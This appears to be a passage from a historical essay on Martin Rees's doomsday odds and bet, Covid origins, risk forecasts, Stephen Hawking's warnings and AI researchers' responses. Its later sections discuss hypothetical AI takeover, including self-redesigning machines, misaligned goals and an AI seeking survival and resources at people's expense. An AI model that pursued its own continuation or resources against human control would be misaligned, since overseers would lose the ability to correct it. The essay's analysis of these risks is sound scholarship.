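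Rees's publishers turned his warning into a forecast of extinction. The American publisher's description of *Our Final Hour* (Rees, 2003) gives even odds that "our species will survive to the end of the twenty-first century". Another description, in an online bibliography, applies the same odds to humanity. *A darker future for our pale blue dot* (Tickell, 2003) reports that the British edition was subtitled *The 50/50 Threat to Humanity's Survival* and that both titles lost a question mark before printing. Rees has joked ever since that the Americans changed "Century" to "Hour" in the title because they like instant gratification.

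The mistake has lasted. A 2018 Vox headline put humanity's chance of surviving the century at 50-50. Even the Cambridge research centre that Rees helped to found lists *Our Final Century* (Rees, 2004) with a blurb about things that could "wipe out mankind". Rees made the mistake easier to make, because right after giving the odds for civilisation he wrote that technology could jeopardise life's potential and foreclose its human and posthuman future, which sounds a lot like extinction.

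In the Reuters report *British Scientist Puts Odds for Apocalypse at 50-50*, Beasley (2003) wrote that Rees "calculates" that the odds of disaster had risen to about 50%, from 20% a hundred years earlier. Rees doesn't seem to have calculated either figure. In 1903 nobody knew that nuclear weapons were possible, so the 20% makes sense only as a judgement in hindsight about how lucky the twentieth century had been. Turney called the 50% "pretty much guesswork", and Rees told Vision that it showed he was "very open-minded" about which way things would go. That is a reasonable view, but readers had no way of telling whether the number expressed uncertainty or knowledge of a danger.

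Rees didn't base the estimate on the doomsday argument, which had accounted for most of Leslie's figure. According to Campbell, Rees was not entirely convinced by such reasoning but admitted it was hard to say what was wrong with it.

Events so far are only a weak test of Rees's 50% estimate. If the risk is spread evenly over the 97 years from 2003 to 2100, a 50% chance of disaster is about 0.7% a year, which leaves about an 85% chance of reaching October 2026 without one. If the risk for the whole period were only 5%, that chance would be about 99%. Someone who first thought the two estimates equally likely should now give Rees's a probability of about 46%. If the danger grows over time, as he expected, the years without a disaster since 2003 are even weaker evidence against him.

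### Defences that improve too

Most reviewers respected the book but doubted its odds. Crispin Tickell, a former British ambassador to the United Nations, placed Rees in a long line of people who had announced the end of the world. He acknowledged that about thirty urban societies had arisen since the last ice age and that only ours remained. But he had "greater faith in human ingenuity and good sense", at least once people had recognised a problem, which he thought might take a catastrophe or two.

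Tickell wished that Rees had written more about new natural diseases such as AIDS and SARS. SARS had only just been contained when Tickell's review appeared, and his criticism seems much stronger after Covid-19. A natural pandemic can do nearly everything Rees feared from an engineered one, and the world prepares for both in many of the same ways.

The most useful criticism of the book came from the science writer Oliver Morton, who argued in his *Guardian* review that defences evolve along with threats. With his image of fingers on buttons, Rees counts the people who might cause a disaster but assumes that defences stay the same. The biology that makes a virus easier to build also makes it easier to detect and treat. If twenty people attempt an attack instead of ten, but each one's chance of success falls from 10% to 5%, the expected number of successful attacks stays the same. To forecast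 rising danger, Rees therefore has to argue that attackers will gain more from new technology than defenders, and the growing number of people capable of an attack is only half of that argument.

The speed of the scientific response to Covid-19 supports Morton, but the number of people who died before vaccines could make much difference supports Rees. Reading the first human genome cost about $3 billion, and the price has since fallen below $1,000. Cheap sequencing let scientists publish the new virus's genome in January 2020, within weeks of the first known cases, and regulators approved vaccines that December. One widely cited study estimates that vaccination prevented more than 14 million deaths in its first year. Such a response would not have been possible in 2003. But close to two million people had died before the vaccines could have much effect, and a deadlier virus would have killed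 many more in the same eleven months.

Timing is the main weakness in Morton's reassurance. Defences that improve on average can still arrive too late for a particular attack, and Rees was worried about the single worst case. He has compared the problem to financial markets, where one sudden loss can wipe out years of gradual gains. Defences also have to reach billions of people to work fully, while a contagious virus can spread from a single release.

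Campbell, by contrast, thought most of the dangers already existed in an early form. He wrote that Rees was "very likely" to win his wager on a biological disaster, though Rees might not live to collect.

### The terms of the bet

Rees posted his prediction in 2002 on Long Bets, a website for wagers on matters of public importance. He predicted that "bioterror or bioerror will lead to one million casualties in a single event", and that this would happen "within a six month period starting no later than Dec 31 2020". He used "bioerror" to mean something that has the same effect as a terror attack but "rises from inadvertence rather than evil ...". He argued that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a catastrophic biological disaster, and that regulation would not stop them all.

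Reviewers in 2003 reported a stake of $1,000 and a million deaths, but the bet is about a million casualties. Ostertag's *All We Have Is Each Other* reproduces the website's terms, which use the highest figure from the World Health Organization, the CDC or "BPHS", presumably a British public health body. Under these terms, casualties should ideally include people who need hospital treatment and exclude deaths the pathogen causes only indirectly. An outbreak could therefore satisfy the bet with far fewer than a million deaths.

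The terms don't define "event". A pandemic that grows from one infection is presumably a single event, while a dozen separate releases of the same virus might not be. The six months could begin as late as the last day of 2020 and run into the middle of 2021. The largest omission is that the terms don't say how to decide what caused an outbreak if people disagree. This mattered a great deal later, but the two men can hardly be blamed for not expecting it.

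Nobody took the bet for about fifteen years. Pinker, a Harvard cognitive scientist who had written two books documenting long-term declines in violence, poverty and disease, accepted in 2017, with a stake of $400. His reasons on the website ran as follows:

1. People overrate disasters they can easily imagine.
2. Pessimists get a reputation for seriousness and optimists one for naivety, so the public hears too many predictions of doom. Most have been false, including the Y2K computer crisis.
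3. When a specific, extreme kind of event has never happened, the odds are against it. A religious cult that contaminated salad bars in Oregon in 1984 made 751 people ill and killed nobody, the anthrax letters killed five people, and the leak at Sverdlovsk killed 66.
4. Very few people want to cause senseless destruction, and fewer still have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a superbug.
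5. Complicated plots tend to go wrong.

The last two reasons are strong answers to Rees on terror, and the evidence on laboratory skill has mostly supported them. They barely apply to error, because an accident requires no intent to kill. The risk of one depends on how many laboratories handle dangerous viruses and how careful they are. The third reason covers accidents, but its list may omit the biggest one. If people did cause the influenza outbreak of 1977, a biological error had already happened on roughly the scale Rees specified. Estimates put the death toll at about 700,000, and many more people must have needed hospital care.

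The odds also favoured Pinker by the time he accepted. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, explains that Long Bets requires even odds and gives the winnings to charity, which he thinks makes it a poor prediction market. Even odds were fair for someone who in 2002 saw a 50% chance of the disaster happening by the end of 2020, but with the same yearly risk, the chance of it happening in the three and a half years after mid-2017 was only about one in eight. Rees said that he fervently hoped to lose, and someone staking a few hundred dollars of charity money to publicise a danger doesn't need fair odds, so the bet is weak evidence of exactly how likely he thought the disaster was.

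### Covid-19 and the origin of the virus

Covid-19 easily passed the threshold. In The Spectator's *Wuhan wager*, the science writer Matt Ridley counted at least half a million confirmed deaths by the end of June 2020 and another 1.4 million by December. But Rees had worded the bet to exclude natural pandemics, and Pinker would not have accepted it otherwise. They agreed that Rees would win if the virus had come from a laboratory and Pinker would win if it had jumped from an animal to people without researchers' involvement.

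The bet fell due in the first week of January 2021. Most experts then favoured an animal origin for Covid-19, which would have made Pinker the winner. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), their joint article in the *New Statesman*, the two men say they agreed at once to wait because they could not dismiss the possibility of a leak from the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In June 2021, when they wrote the article, most experts still considered an animal origin more probable, but Rees and Pinker thought waiting had been wise. They also suspected that nobody would ever settle the question.

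In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a substitute test, because a bet that required certainty might never be settled. According to Ridley, Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of eleven had said that a laboratory leak was more likely than not. The list included the CDC, the World Health Organization, the Chinese agency and several European and Asian ones. In *Betting men* (Pinker, 2024), a letter to the *Spectator*, Pinker explained that they had taken the test from Metaculus, a website where people forecast public events. A Metaculus question that matches Ridley's description, *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020), resolved as "No".

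Pinker won by the agreed test. Neither man seems to have announced a payment, though Ridley wrote in December 2024 that the loser would pay at the end of the month.

The test was very hard for Rees to pass, whatever had happened in Wuhan. Ridley found that most of the agencies on the list had expressed no view and had no particular reason to. One of them, Public Health England, no longer existed. The result reflects the agencies' silence, which is only slight evidence about where the virus came from. Pinker didn't claim otherwise. He told Ridley that he was uncertain but would put the chance of a laboratory leak at 0.6, so he won a bet that he thought he should probably have lost. Rees thought the odds had "tilted in favour" of a laboratory origin.

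In his letter, Pinker described a conflict between the scientific principle of revising beliefs as evidence comes in and a bet's need for a fixed criterion and deadline. He and Rees had already moved the deadline once to be fair to the evidence. If they had moved it again, neither of them could ever have lost the bet.

Official inquiries have not agreed either. A subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded in December 2024 that a laboratory accident was the most likely origin. The CIA said the same the following month, with low confidence. Fortune (2025) reported that the CIA had reanalysed existing intelligence without new evidence and still considered both explanations plausible. The FBI and the Department of Energy already leaned towards a laboratory origin, while four other American intelligence agencies had leaned towards a natural one. None of these bodies was on the list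 of eleven, so their findings would not have helped Rees even if they had all agreed with him in time.

The World Health Organization's scientific advisory group reported on the origin of COVID-19 in June 2025, after about three and a half years of work. Twenty-three of its 27 original members summarised their findings in *Nature*, in an article that the University of Nebraska Medical Center reposted as *COVID’s origins*. They found that most of the peer-reviewed evidence supports an animal origin. But the group could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not supplied the early genetic sequences and laboratory records the group had asked for. As of October 2026 the origin is still unknown, and it may remain unknown without those records.

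If the virus did leak, Rees was right about the size of the disaster and about error as its cause, but wrong about who would cause it. He had written mostly about loners, while the people involved would have been professional scientists at a government institute, working with their superiors' approval. If it did not leak, he lost the bet, but a single outcome is weak evidence of whether the danger was 5% or 40%.

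### Later forecasts of catastrophe and extinction

Rees made his estimate alone. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people estimated such risks more systematically. Eighty were experts, either on particular dangers or on extinction in general, and 89 were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of answering short-term questions about world events. They made individual forecasts, then discussed them in teams, and could earn prizes for arguments that changed others' minds.

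The institute counted an event as a catastrophe if it killed more than 10% of humanity within five years, and as extinction if it left fewer than 5,000 people alive. The median forecasts for the period up to 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen | 0.8% | 3% |
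| Extinction from an engineered pathogen | 0.01% | 1% |

The first row is the fairest comparison for Rees, since a full-scale nuclear war would probably kill more than a tenth of humanity. His 50% is two and a half times the experts' figure and more than five times the superforecasters', which is pessimistic but still within the range that informed people debate. His publishers' misquotation would require a comparison with the second row, where 50% is about eight times the experts' figure and fifty times the superforecasters', and so makes his forecast look extreme.

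The comparison is imperfect because the tournament counted only catastrophes that killed at least a tenth of the world's people within five years. Years of terrorism and failing institutions of the kind Rees described might ruin a civilisation without killing that many people that quickly. Including such cases would bring the forecasters' numbers closer to his, though it is hard to say by how much.

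The tournament does not show that Rees was wrong either. Superforecasters and experts discussed the risks for months, but their estimates barely converged, and nobody has a record of accuracy on questions about 2100. When the institute checked the forecasts that had come due by 2025, the two groups had done about equally well, and both had badly underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given an AI system a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6%. An AI system reached that standard in July 2025.

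The philosopher Toby Ord, who had pointed out the problem of flawed safety arguments, gave his own estimates in *The Precipice* in 2020. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six, and the chance of one from an engineered pandemic at one in thirty. He thought the natural risks were much smaller, arguing that humans and similar species have lasted too long for natural extinction risks to exceed 0.1% a century. *Exaggerating the risks*, an essay that criticises his biological estimate, quotes this argument and accepts it. If the argument is right, almost any large estimate of extinction risk this century has to rest on things that people might do, for which the fossil record provides no evidence.

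A second study from the institute, published in July 2025, is closer to the bet. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated how likely people were to cause an epidemic that killed more than 100,000, either deliberately or by accident. That threshold is roughly similar to the bet's million casualties, which include hospital patients. The experts' median estimate was 0.3% a year. Over the eighteen and a half years from Rees's prediction to his deadline, that rate gives a chance of about 5%, a tenth of what even odds imply.

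The experts raised their estimate to 1.5% a year on the assumption that AI systems could match a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Most expected this to happen after 2030, but when the researchers checked, a model available in April 2025 had apparently already done it. At 1.5% a year, the chance over a period as long as Rees's would be about 24%. The experts also thought that safeguards on the models and checks on orders for synthetic DNA could bring the risk back down to about 0.4% a year. This estimate puts numbers on Morton's point. However, the beginners in the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models mostly failed, so a good score on a written test may overstate how much a model helps in practice.

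### Rees's later views

Rees has kept to the main argument of his book. In the *New Statesman* he and Pinker described the "real nightmare" as a deranged loner with expertise in biotechnology, perhaps someone who thought there were too many people and didn't care who was infected. Rees cited the scientists in Edmonton, Canada, who had by then built the extinct horsepox virus from synthetic DNA, which implied that others could build smallpox. He also cited the 2007 leak from the Pirbright laboratory in Surrey that started an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease among British cattle. In a preface to *The Era of Global Risk*, a later collection of essays, he wrote that the Earth had existed for 45 million centuries and that this was the first in which one species could decide the future of the biosphere.

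Rees gave up the post of Astronomer Royal in 2025, after thirty years. His bet depended on what had happened in Wuhan, but when Ridley congratulated him on winning, he replied, "I hope we never do find out what happened in Wuhan." He feared that identifying a culprit would make relations between the United States and China even worse.

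## Stephen Hawking's warnings, 2001 to 2018

Hawking gave his warnings mostly in short answers to interviewers, a few speeches and one co-written newspaper article, so he had less room to qualify them than Rees had in his book. People often quote his answers without the questions. He also reused old passages a good deal, since composing a sentence with his equipment took minutes, and newspapers sometimes presented years-old remarks as new.

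### A lecture from 1996

Many of Hawking's later phrases come from his 1996 lecture *Life in the Universe*. He argued that humans now evolve mainly outside their DNA. He estimated that the useful information in our genes had changed by about one bit a year since we split from the apes, while new books in English added about a hundred billion bits a year, though he considered most of it garbage. But he warned that people still had the aggressive instincts of cavemen, which "could destroy the entire human race". He thought nuclear war was the most immediate danger, and also mentioned a genetically engineered virus and an unstable greenhouse effect.

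Hawking expected some people to redesign their own genes even if governments banned it. He said unimproved humans "won't be able to compete" and would presumably "die out, or become unimportant". He also imagined machines that would travel between the stars, mine planets to build more machines and eventually replace life based on DNA. He did not include these machines in his list of dangers.

### Two interviews in 2001

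In September 2001 the *Observer* reported that Hawking wanted people to modify their genes to keep ahead of intelligent machines (Paton Walsh, *Alter our DNA or robots will take over, warns Hawking*, 2001). Hawking made the remarks in an interview with the German magazine *Focus*. Sue Mayer of GeneWatch, a policy research group, called the idea naive.

The website KurzweilAI then asked Hawking for his original English answer, which Angelica (2001) published in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*. *Focus* had asked whether robots or a genetically engineered super race would be more likely to succeed humanity. Hawking answered that genetic engineering could improve people but would be slow, because each change takes about 18 years to show an effect, whereas computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He saw "a real danger that computers will develop intelligence, and take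 over". He said humanity urgently needed to connect computers directly to the brain, so that they would add to human intelligence.

The *Observer* report gave the doubling time as one month and put genetic engineering first. On Hawking's own figures, computing power would double twelve times while the first engineered children grew up, making computers about 4,000 times as powerful. Kurzweil had called the reported remedy of genetic engineering unrealistic for much the same reason, and in *Response to Stephen Hawking* he agreed with the proposal for brain connections. But the *Observer* also quoted Hawking as saying that people should follow the genetic road if they want biology to stay ahead of electronics. That sentence is not in the answer Hawking supplied, so he may have had more hope for genetic engineering than the correction suggests.

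He gave the second interview to the *Daily Telegraph* in October. The transcript, *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything* (Highfield, 2001), includes the same answer about genes and computers almost word for word. The headlines were about biological threats instead. *Humans are done for, says Hawking* (Mail & Guardian, 2001) quoted him as being more worried about biology than nuclear weapons in the long term, because nuclear weapons need large facilities while genetic engineering needs only a small laboratory. He said the danger was that "either by accident or design, we create a virus that destroys us".

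Joy had drawn the same contrast the year before, and Rees would soon call accidents "bioerror" and deliberate attacks "bioterror". Hawking's remark had extra force because someone was mailing anthrax to American newsrooms and politicians that month.

Hawking doubted that humanity would last another thousand years unless it spread into space, because of "too many accidents that can befall life on a single planet". He called himself an optimist, though, and said that we would reach the stars. Newspapers reported his view, somewhat inaccurately, as a prediction that a virus would probably wipe out humanity within a thousand years.

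Benny Peiser, who studied apocalyptic movements at Liverpool John Moores University, called the prediction "regrettable hype" (Britt 2001, *Stephen Hawking's Doomsday Prediction Called 'Regrettable Hype'*). He complained that Hawking chose his doomsday scenarios arbitrarily, since he had warned a year earlier that global warming might make Earth like Venus. This is a fair criticism of Hawking's explanations, though several dangers can be real at once. Peiser also argued that humans and their ancestors had survived ice ages, asteroid impacts and plagues for more than five million years. Like Ord's later argument from the fossil record, this argument is reassuring only about natural disasters.

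### The case for space, 2006 to 2008

In June 2006 Hawking told an audience in Hong Kong that sudden warming, nuclear war, an engineered virus or something nobody had thought of might wipe out life on Earth. AFP (2006) reported that he expected a settlement on the Moon within 20 years and one on Mars within 40. That November he told BBC radio that "our future should be safe" once people had independent colonies in space, according to Centauri Dreams' *Hawking* (2006). He thought this would mean going to another star, since nowhere else in the solar system is like the Earth.

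Hawking didn't find every proposed catastrophe plausible. He advised against worrying about black holes, a subject on which he was an expert. In *NASA's 50th Anniversary Lecture By Professor Stephen Hawking*, given in 2008, the host passes on thanks from John Marburger, a former director of Brookhaven, and credits that advice with allowing the laboratory's collider to go ahead.

### The article and the BBC interview of 2014

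In May 2014, Hawking published an article in The Independent with Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The headline named only Hawking. The film *Transcendence*, about a scientist who becomes a superintelligent computer, was in cinemas at the time. The four wrote that dismissing superintelligent machines as science fiction might be "our worst mistake in history".

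They argued that no physical law prevents particles from being arranged to compute better than a brain does, and credited Good with the idea that superhuman machines could repeatedly improve their own design. In the short term, they wrote, the impact of AI depends on who controls it, and in the long term "on whether it can be controlled at all". They said people were responding to AI as if a superior alien civilisation had sent a message that it would arrive in a few decades, and we had replied only that we'd leave the lights on. They wanted much more research on the risks, but gave no probability of disaster.

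Hawking gave his most famous warning about AI in an interview the BBC broadcast on 2 December 2014, in which he demonstrated his new speech software. Intel had built the system, and the company SwiftKey had helped to make it learn how he wrote and suggest his next word. He gave the warning in reply to a question about this technology, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

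According to AFP (2014), Hawking first said that the primitive forms of AI people already had were "very useful", then that he thought "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He expected such an AI to start redesigning itself, faster and faster. He said people "couldn't compete and would be superseded" because of "slow biological evolution".

Hawking was warning about "full" AI, meaning machines that could match or surpass humans, rather than tools like predictive text, and by saying "could" he left the outcome open. The BBC also quoted Rollo Carpenter, the creator of the chat program Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge "for a decently long time". He and Hawking disagreed about how likely the bad outcome was, but Carpenter accepted that a machine cleverer than us might help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us.

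A reply in The Conversation pointed out that the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff had given a similar warning in 1967. Solomonoff saw no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future but wanted people to think hard about the dangers in advance. According to the Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, Hawking also gave the *Financial Times* his 2001 answer about genes and computers and added the phrase about slow biological evolution.

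### Competence, ants and a will of its own

Hawking gave his most careful answers about AI in a 2015 question session on Reddit, where he had time to write them. Users submitted questions on 27 July, and he chose which to answer and replied in October, according to the archived *Science AMA Series*. *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015) reproduces his answers on AI.

A teacher complained that the press made Hawking sound as if he feared an evil machine. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresented such views, and wrote that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence". He argued that a superintelligent AI would be very good at achieving its goals, which would be bad for us if those goals weren't aligned with ours. He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill anyway.

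Hawking told another questioner that researchers did not agree on when human-level AI would arrive, and that nobody should trust anyone who claimed to know. He said the critical point would come when an AI became better than humans at designing AI. After that, its intelligence might exceed ours by more than ours exceeds a snail's. He also worried that the owners of machines might keep the wealth and leave most people miserably poor.

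In October 2016 Hawking spoke at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge. The transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity* repeats several sentences from the 2014 article with small changes, so it is hard to say which were originally his. He said that AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and that "We do not yet know which." He also said that AI might develop "a will of its own", which unfortunately revived the idea he had helped the teacher to correct.

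In November 2017 Hawking told *Wired* that he feared AI "may replace humans altogether". The Independent's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence 'may replace humans altogether'* reports that he expected someone to create an AI that would keep improving itself until it became a new form of life superior to people. This was close to his 1996 lecture, in which he had counted computer viruses as life.

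When Hawking died in March 2018, he was still working on his last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, according to the New York Journal of Books. It came out that October. World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) describes genetically engineered people who outpace everyone else, and quotes the line "There is no time to wait for Darwinian evolution". That line and the account of the superhumans come almost unchanged from his lecture 22 years earlier, while the ant analogy comes from Reddit.

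### The argument put together

*Brief Answers to the Big Questions* has a chapter on whether AI will outsmart us, which brings together much of what Hawking had said before. Put in order, the argument in that chapter and his earlier statements runs like this:

1. Nothing in physics prevents machines from equalling human intelligence or exceeding it.
2. A machine that is better than people at designing AI can redesign itself, faster and faster.
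3. Human brains change only as fast as biological evolution allows.
4. The machine's goals need not match ours.
5. People therefore couldn't compete with it, and it would supersede them.

The claim about physics is closest to Hawking's own subject, though it was an old idea by 2014. In the Cambridge speech he based it on the belief that there is "no deep difference" between what a brain and a computer can achieve. This argument assumes that brains think by physical means, and it shows only that such machines are possible. Nobody has built Drexler's assemblers, for example, though they don't break any known physical law either.

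Self-improvement is Good's idea, and it depends on the gains staying large. Hawking said that the rate of improvement would keep increasing but didn't argue for it. His 2001 answer relied on a different process, the regular doubling of computer power. People produce this doubling by building better chips, and they could stop, whereas a machine that redesigned itself might not need people.

The comparison with slow evolution is Hawking's contribution, and his 1996 lecture contains the best objection to it. If people now develop mainly by accumulating knowledge outside their genes, we can't judge how fast they can respond to machines from the speed of genetic change. They can write laws, build defences and use other machines. Hawking would presumably answer that brains produced by evolution still have to absorb all this knowledge. He calculated that reading a national library at a book a day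 would take about 15,000 years. His argument therefore works only if tools can't overcome the brain's limits, but in 2001 he hoped that connecting brains to computers would overcome them.

Hawking's point about goals comes from AI researchers. Russell argued in 2014 that the danger lay in machines that are good at making decisions but have the wrong objectives, and that consciousness had little to do with it. Hawking credited a related idea to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. The ant example may not be Hawking's own either, since Tegmark used it in nearly the same words around that time. This step in the argument holds only if people fail to give a powerful machine the right goals and then cannot correct them.

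### From "couldn't compete" to "would be superseded"

Losing a competition doesn't always mean being replaced. No human can beat the best chess programs, but people still play chess, because the programs have no use for the players' homes or food. Horses were replaced when tractors and cars took over their work, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than 20 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960. This happened even though engines have no desires, because farmers had kept the animals for their labour and decided how many to breed.

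Humans could meet the same fate as horses only if somebody or something else controlled what we need to live. Hawking's BBC answer doesn't explain how machines would get that control. He had left the same gap in 1996, when he said that unimproved humans would "presumably" die out or become unimportant. Those are very different fates, and "superseded" could mean either.

A biologist raised this problem in the Reddit session. The biologist wrote that species compete for resources because billions of years of natural selection have favoured those that reproduce, and that there was no reason to think an AI would be interested in reproducing. Hawking agreed that a designed machine could have any goals. But he gave Omohundro's argument that an extremely intelligent AI would probably try to survive and acquire resources, because both help it to achieve almost any other goal. "This can cause problems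 for humans whose resources get taken away," he wrote.

This supplies the premise missing from the BBC interview, and it is a good reply, but it doesn't apply equally to every machine. An AI whose goal is to prove as many theorems as possible can always use another computer. One that has to translate a letter by Friday, and has no goals after that, has much less reason to seize a power station. For extinction to follow, the machine must also be able to act in the world, and people must be unable to stop it. A strong case that AI would cause extinction would have to show that all this is likely. Hawking showed at most that it is possible, which supports a claim about as strong as his own wording, that AI "could spell the end".

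Even without any such machine, owners might replace workers one firm at a time, as in Moravec's scenario, until most people had no economic power. Hawking's answer about machine-produced wealth suggests a similar outcome. People without economic power could still vote, at least for a while, so they might become unimportant without dying out.

### From viruses to machines

After 2014 people knew Hawking mainly for his warnings about AI, but the order of his statements only partly supports the idea that he had changed his mind about what was most dangerous.

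| Date | Occasion | Dangers he named |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Lecture | Nuclear war, engineered virus, greenhouse effect |
| September 2001 | *Focus* interview | Computers taking over |
| October 2001 | *Telegraph* interview | Engineered virus, nuclear weapons, computers taking over |
| June 2006 | Hong Kong visit | Global warming, nuclear war, engineered virus |
| November 2006 | BBC radio | Asteroid, nuclear war |
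| December 2014 | BBC interview | AI |
| January 2016 | BBC Reith Lecture | Nuclear war, global warming, engineered viruses |
| October 2016 | Cambridge speech | AI, including autonomous weapons |
| November 2017 | *Wired* interview | AI |

The dangers Hawking named depended a lot on what people asked him about. In 2001, he warned about both viruses and computers within a few weeks. In January 2016, more than a year after the BBC interview on AI, The Independent reported a list that was nearly the same as the one from 1996 and left out AI. He talked about AI much more often from 2014, when the field was advancing quickly and he was in touch with Russell and Tegmark. But he doesn't seem to have stopped worrying about viruses, and he never ranked viruses and AI against each other as he had ranked biology and nuclear weapons in 2001.

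### Leaving Earth

Hawking's remedy, which was to settle space, changed less than his list of dangers. Live Science reported that at the Reith Lecture he said a disaster might be quite unlikely in a given year but was "a near certainty in the next thousand or 10 thousand years". He said that by then people should have spread to other planets and stars, so that a disaster on Earth would not end the species. He didn't expect self-sustaining colonies for at least a hundred years.

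Together, these two statements imply a risk of between about 3% and 26% that disaster comes before the remedy is available, if near certainty means 95% and the yearly risk is steady. Reaching 95% in a thousand years takes a risk of about 0.3% a year, or 26% over a century. Reaching it in ten thousand years takes about 0.03% a year, or 3% over a century. Hawking gave no source for the yearly risk, and a disaster on that scale need not kill everyone.

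His dates for space travel were also too early. In June 2017 he wanted leading nations to send astronauts to the Moon by 2020 and build a base there within 30 years (Segarra, 2017, *Stephen Hawking*). As of October 2026, nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972.

Joy had rejected escape into space in 2000, partly because the dangers might travel with the settlers or follow them later. This objection is stronger for some dangers than for others. An asteroid that hit the Earth would not also hit Mars. A virus could travel with passengers, but the trip to Mars takes more than six months, long enough for symptoms of most infections to appear, and a settlement could turn ships away. War is harder to escape. Hawking thought it was rooted in an aggressive instinct that all humans share, which settlers would take with them.

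Several settlements might still be safer than one. Suppose each has a 10% chance of destroying itself in a century. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both of two settlements is 1%, and the chance of losing all of three is 0.1%. If one cause can reach them all, the chance of losing them all stays at about 10%, however many there are. Hawking specified "independent" colonies, and his remedy depends on that independence.

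Intelligent machines are the danger most likely to reach every human settlement. A program could reach Mars by radio in less than half an hour. Hawking himself had explained in 1996 that machines would travel between the stars more easily than people because they could last long enough for the journey. Settlers would therefore be fleeing something better suited to space than they were. World Economic Forum (2017) nevertheless presented AI as one of his reasons for wanting a second home for humanity. If he did mean it that way, it was his weakest reason for settling space.

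For most of the other dangers, there are cheaper refuges on Earth. Even after a nuclear war, Earth would have breathable air and far more usable water and soil than Mars. A well-stocked shelter or a remote island could probably keep some people alive through many of the same disasters. A colony would be the better refuge only if something made the whole planet uninhabitable or hunted down survivors. Even then, the colony would save the species, but nearly everyone on Earth would die.

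Hawking knew that colonies would come too late to help this century. According to Varsity's *Hawking warns that humanity faces disaster from man-made threats*, he said in January 2016, "We are not going to stop making progress, or reverse it ..." This put him closer to Kurzweil than to Joy, since he wanted to manage the technologies without giving any of them up. In March 2017 he suggested to *The Times* that control might require "some form of world government", but he said little about how to set one up.

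## How AI researchers and governments received the warnings about AI

Hawking told the BBC in 2014 that AI could end the human race. A group of leading AI researchers had considered similar claims in 2009 and mostly doubted them, but by 2023 several of the best-known people in the field were saying much the same as Hawking.

### The Asilomar panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel to consider where the field's work might lead. Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired it with him. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 participants, including Andrew Ng and Oren Etzioni, who both later became prominent critics of warnings like Hawking's. After months of emails and phone calls, the panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, a site chosen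 partly because of the biologists' meeting there in 1975.

That August, Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported that the panel doubted there would be an intelligence explosion or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that studied these fears wanted to tell the public how unlikely such outcomes were and turn attention to nearer problems. Other members considered privacy, liability for an autonomous system's mistakes, and malicious software that might secretly study a person or company for a long time before doing damage. The panel did agree that research on verifying how complex systems behave would be valuable. Some members also wanted a proper definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was.

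The report offers little argument for the panel's confidence, but it does attribute the lack of urgency to the field's slow progress. Biologists in 1975 had faced sudden advances, whereas AI scientists openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. This was a sensible reason for calm in 2009, but only while progress stayed slow.

Progress later sped up. According to Selman, in *Intelligence Explosion*, an undated set of slides, "a good fraction of AI researchers" felt differently five years after the panel. He thought this was mainly because machine perception had finally started to work. For decades researchers had written programs that could plan and reason if something else told them what was around them, but no system could do that. Neural networks with far more data and computing power then began to recognise images and speech, which made many of the older techniques useful as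 well.

### Two open letters

In January 2015 Hawking and many of these researchers signed the same letter. The letter followed a conference in Puerto Rico organised by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Max Tegmark and others had recently founded. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from CSER, the Cambridge centre that Rees helped to found, counted over 70 scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories.

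The letter is mildly worded. The signatories called the potential benefits of AI huge and asked for more research on making it robust and beneficial, because "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They attached a list of research topics, from law and economics to computer security. The letter itself doesn't contain the words "extinction" or "superintelligence", or any forecast of when machines might match people.

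This restraint made the letter easy to sign. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists Hawking, Rees and Elon Musk among its signatories, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, the three researchers most closely associated with modern neural networks. At least eight members of the 2009 panel signed, including Etzioni. The signatures show that leading researchers now considered safety a proper subject for research. They are poor evidence that the field had come to share Hawking's view, because someone who thought his BBC remark was nonsense could still want AI systems to do what people intend. Four days after the letter's date, Musk announced a gift of $10 million for AI safety research, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

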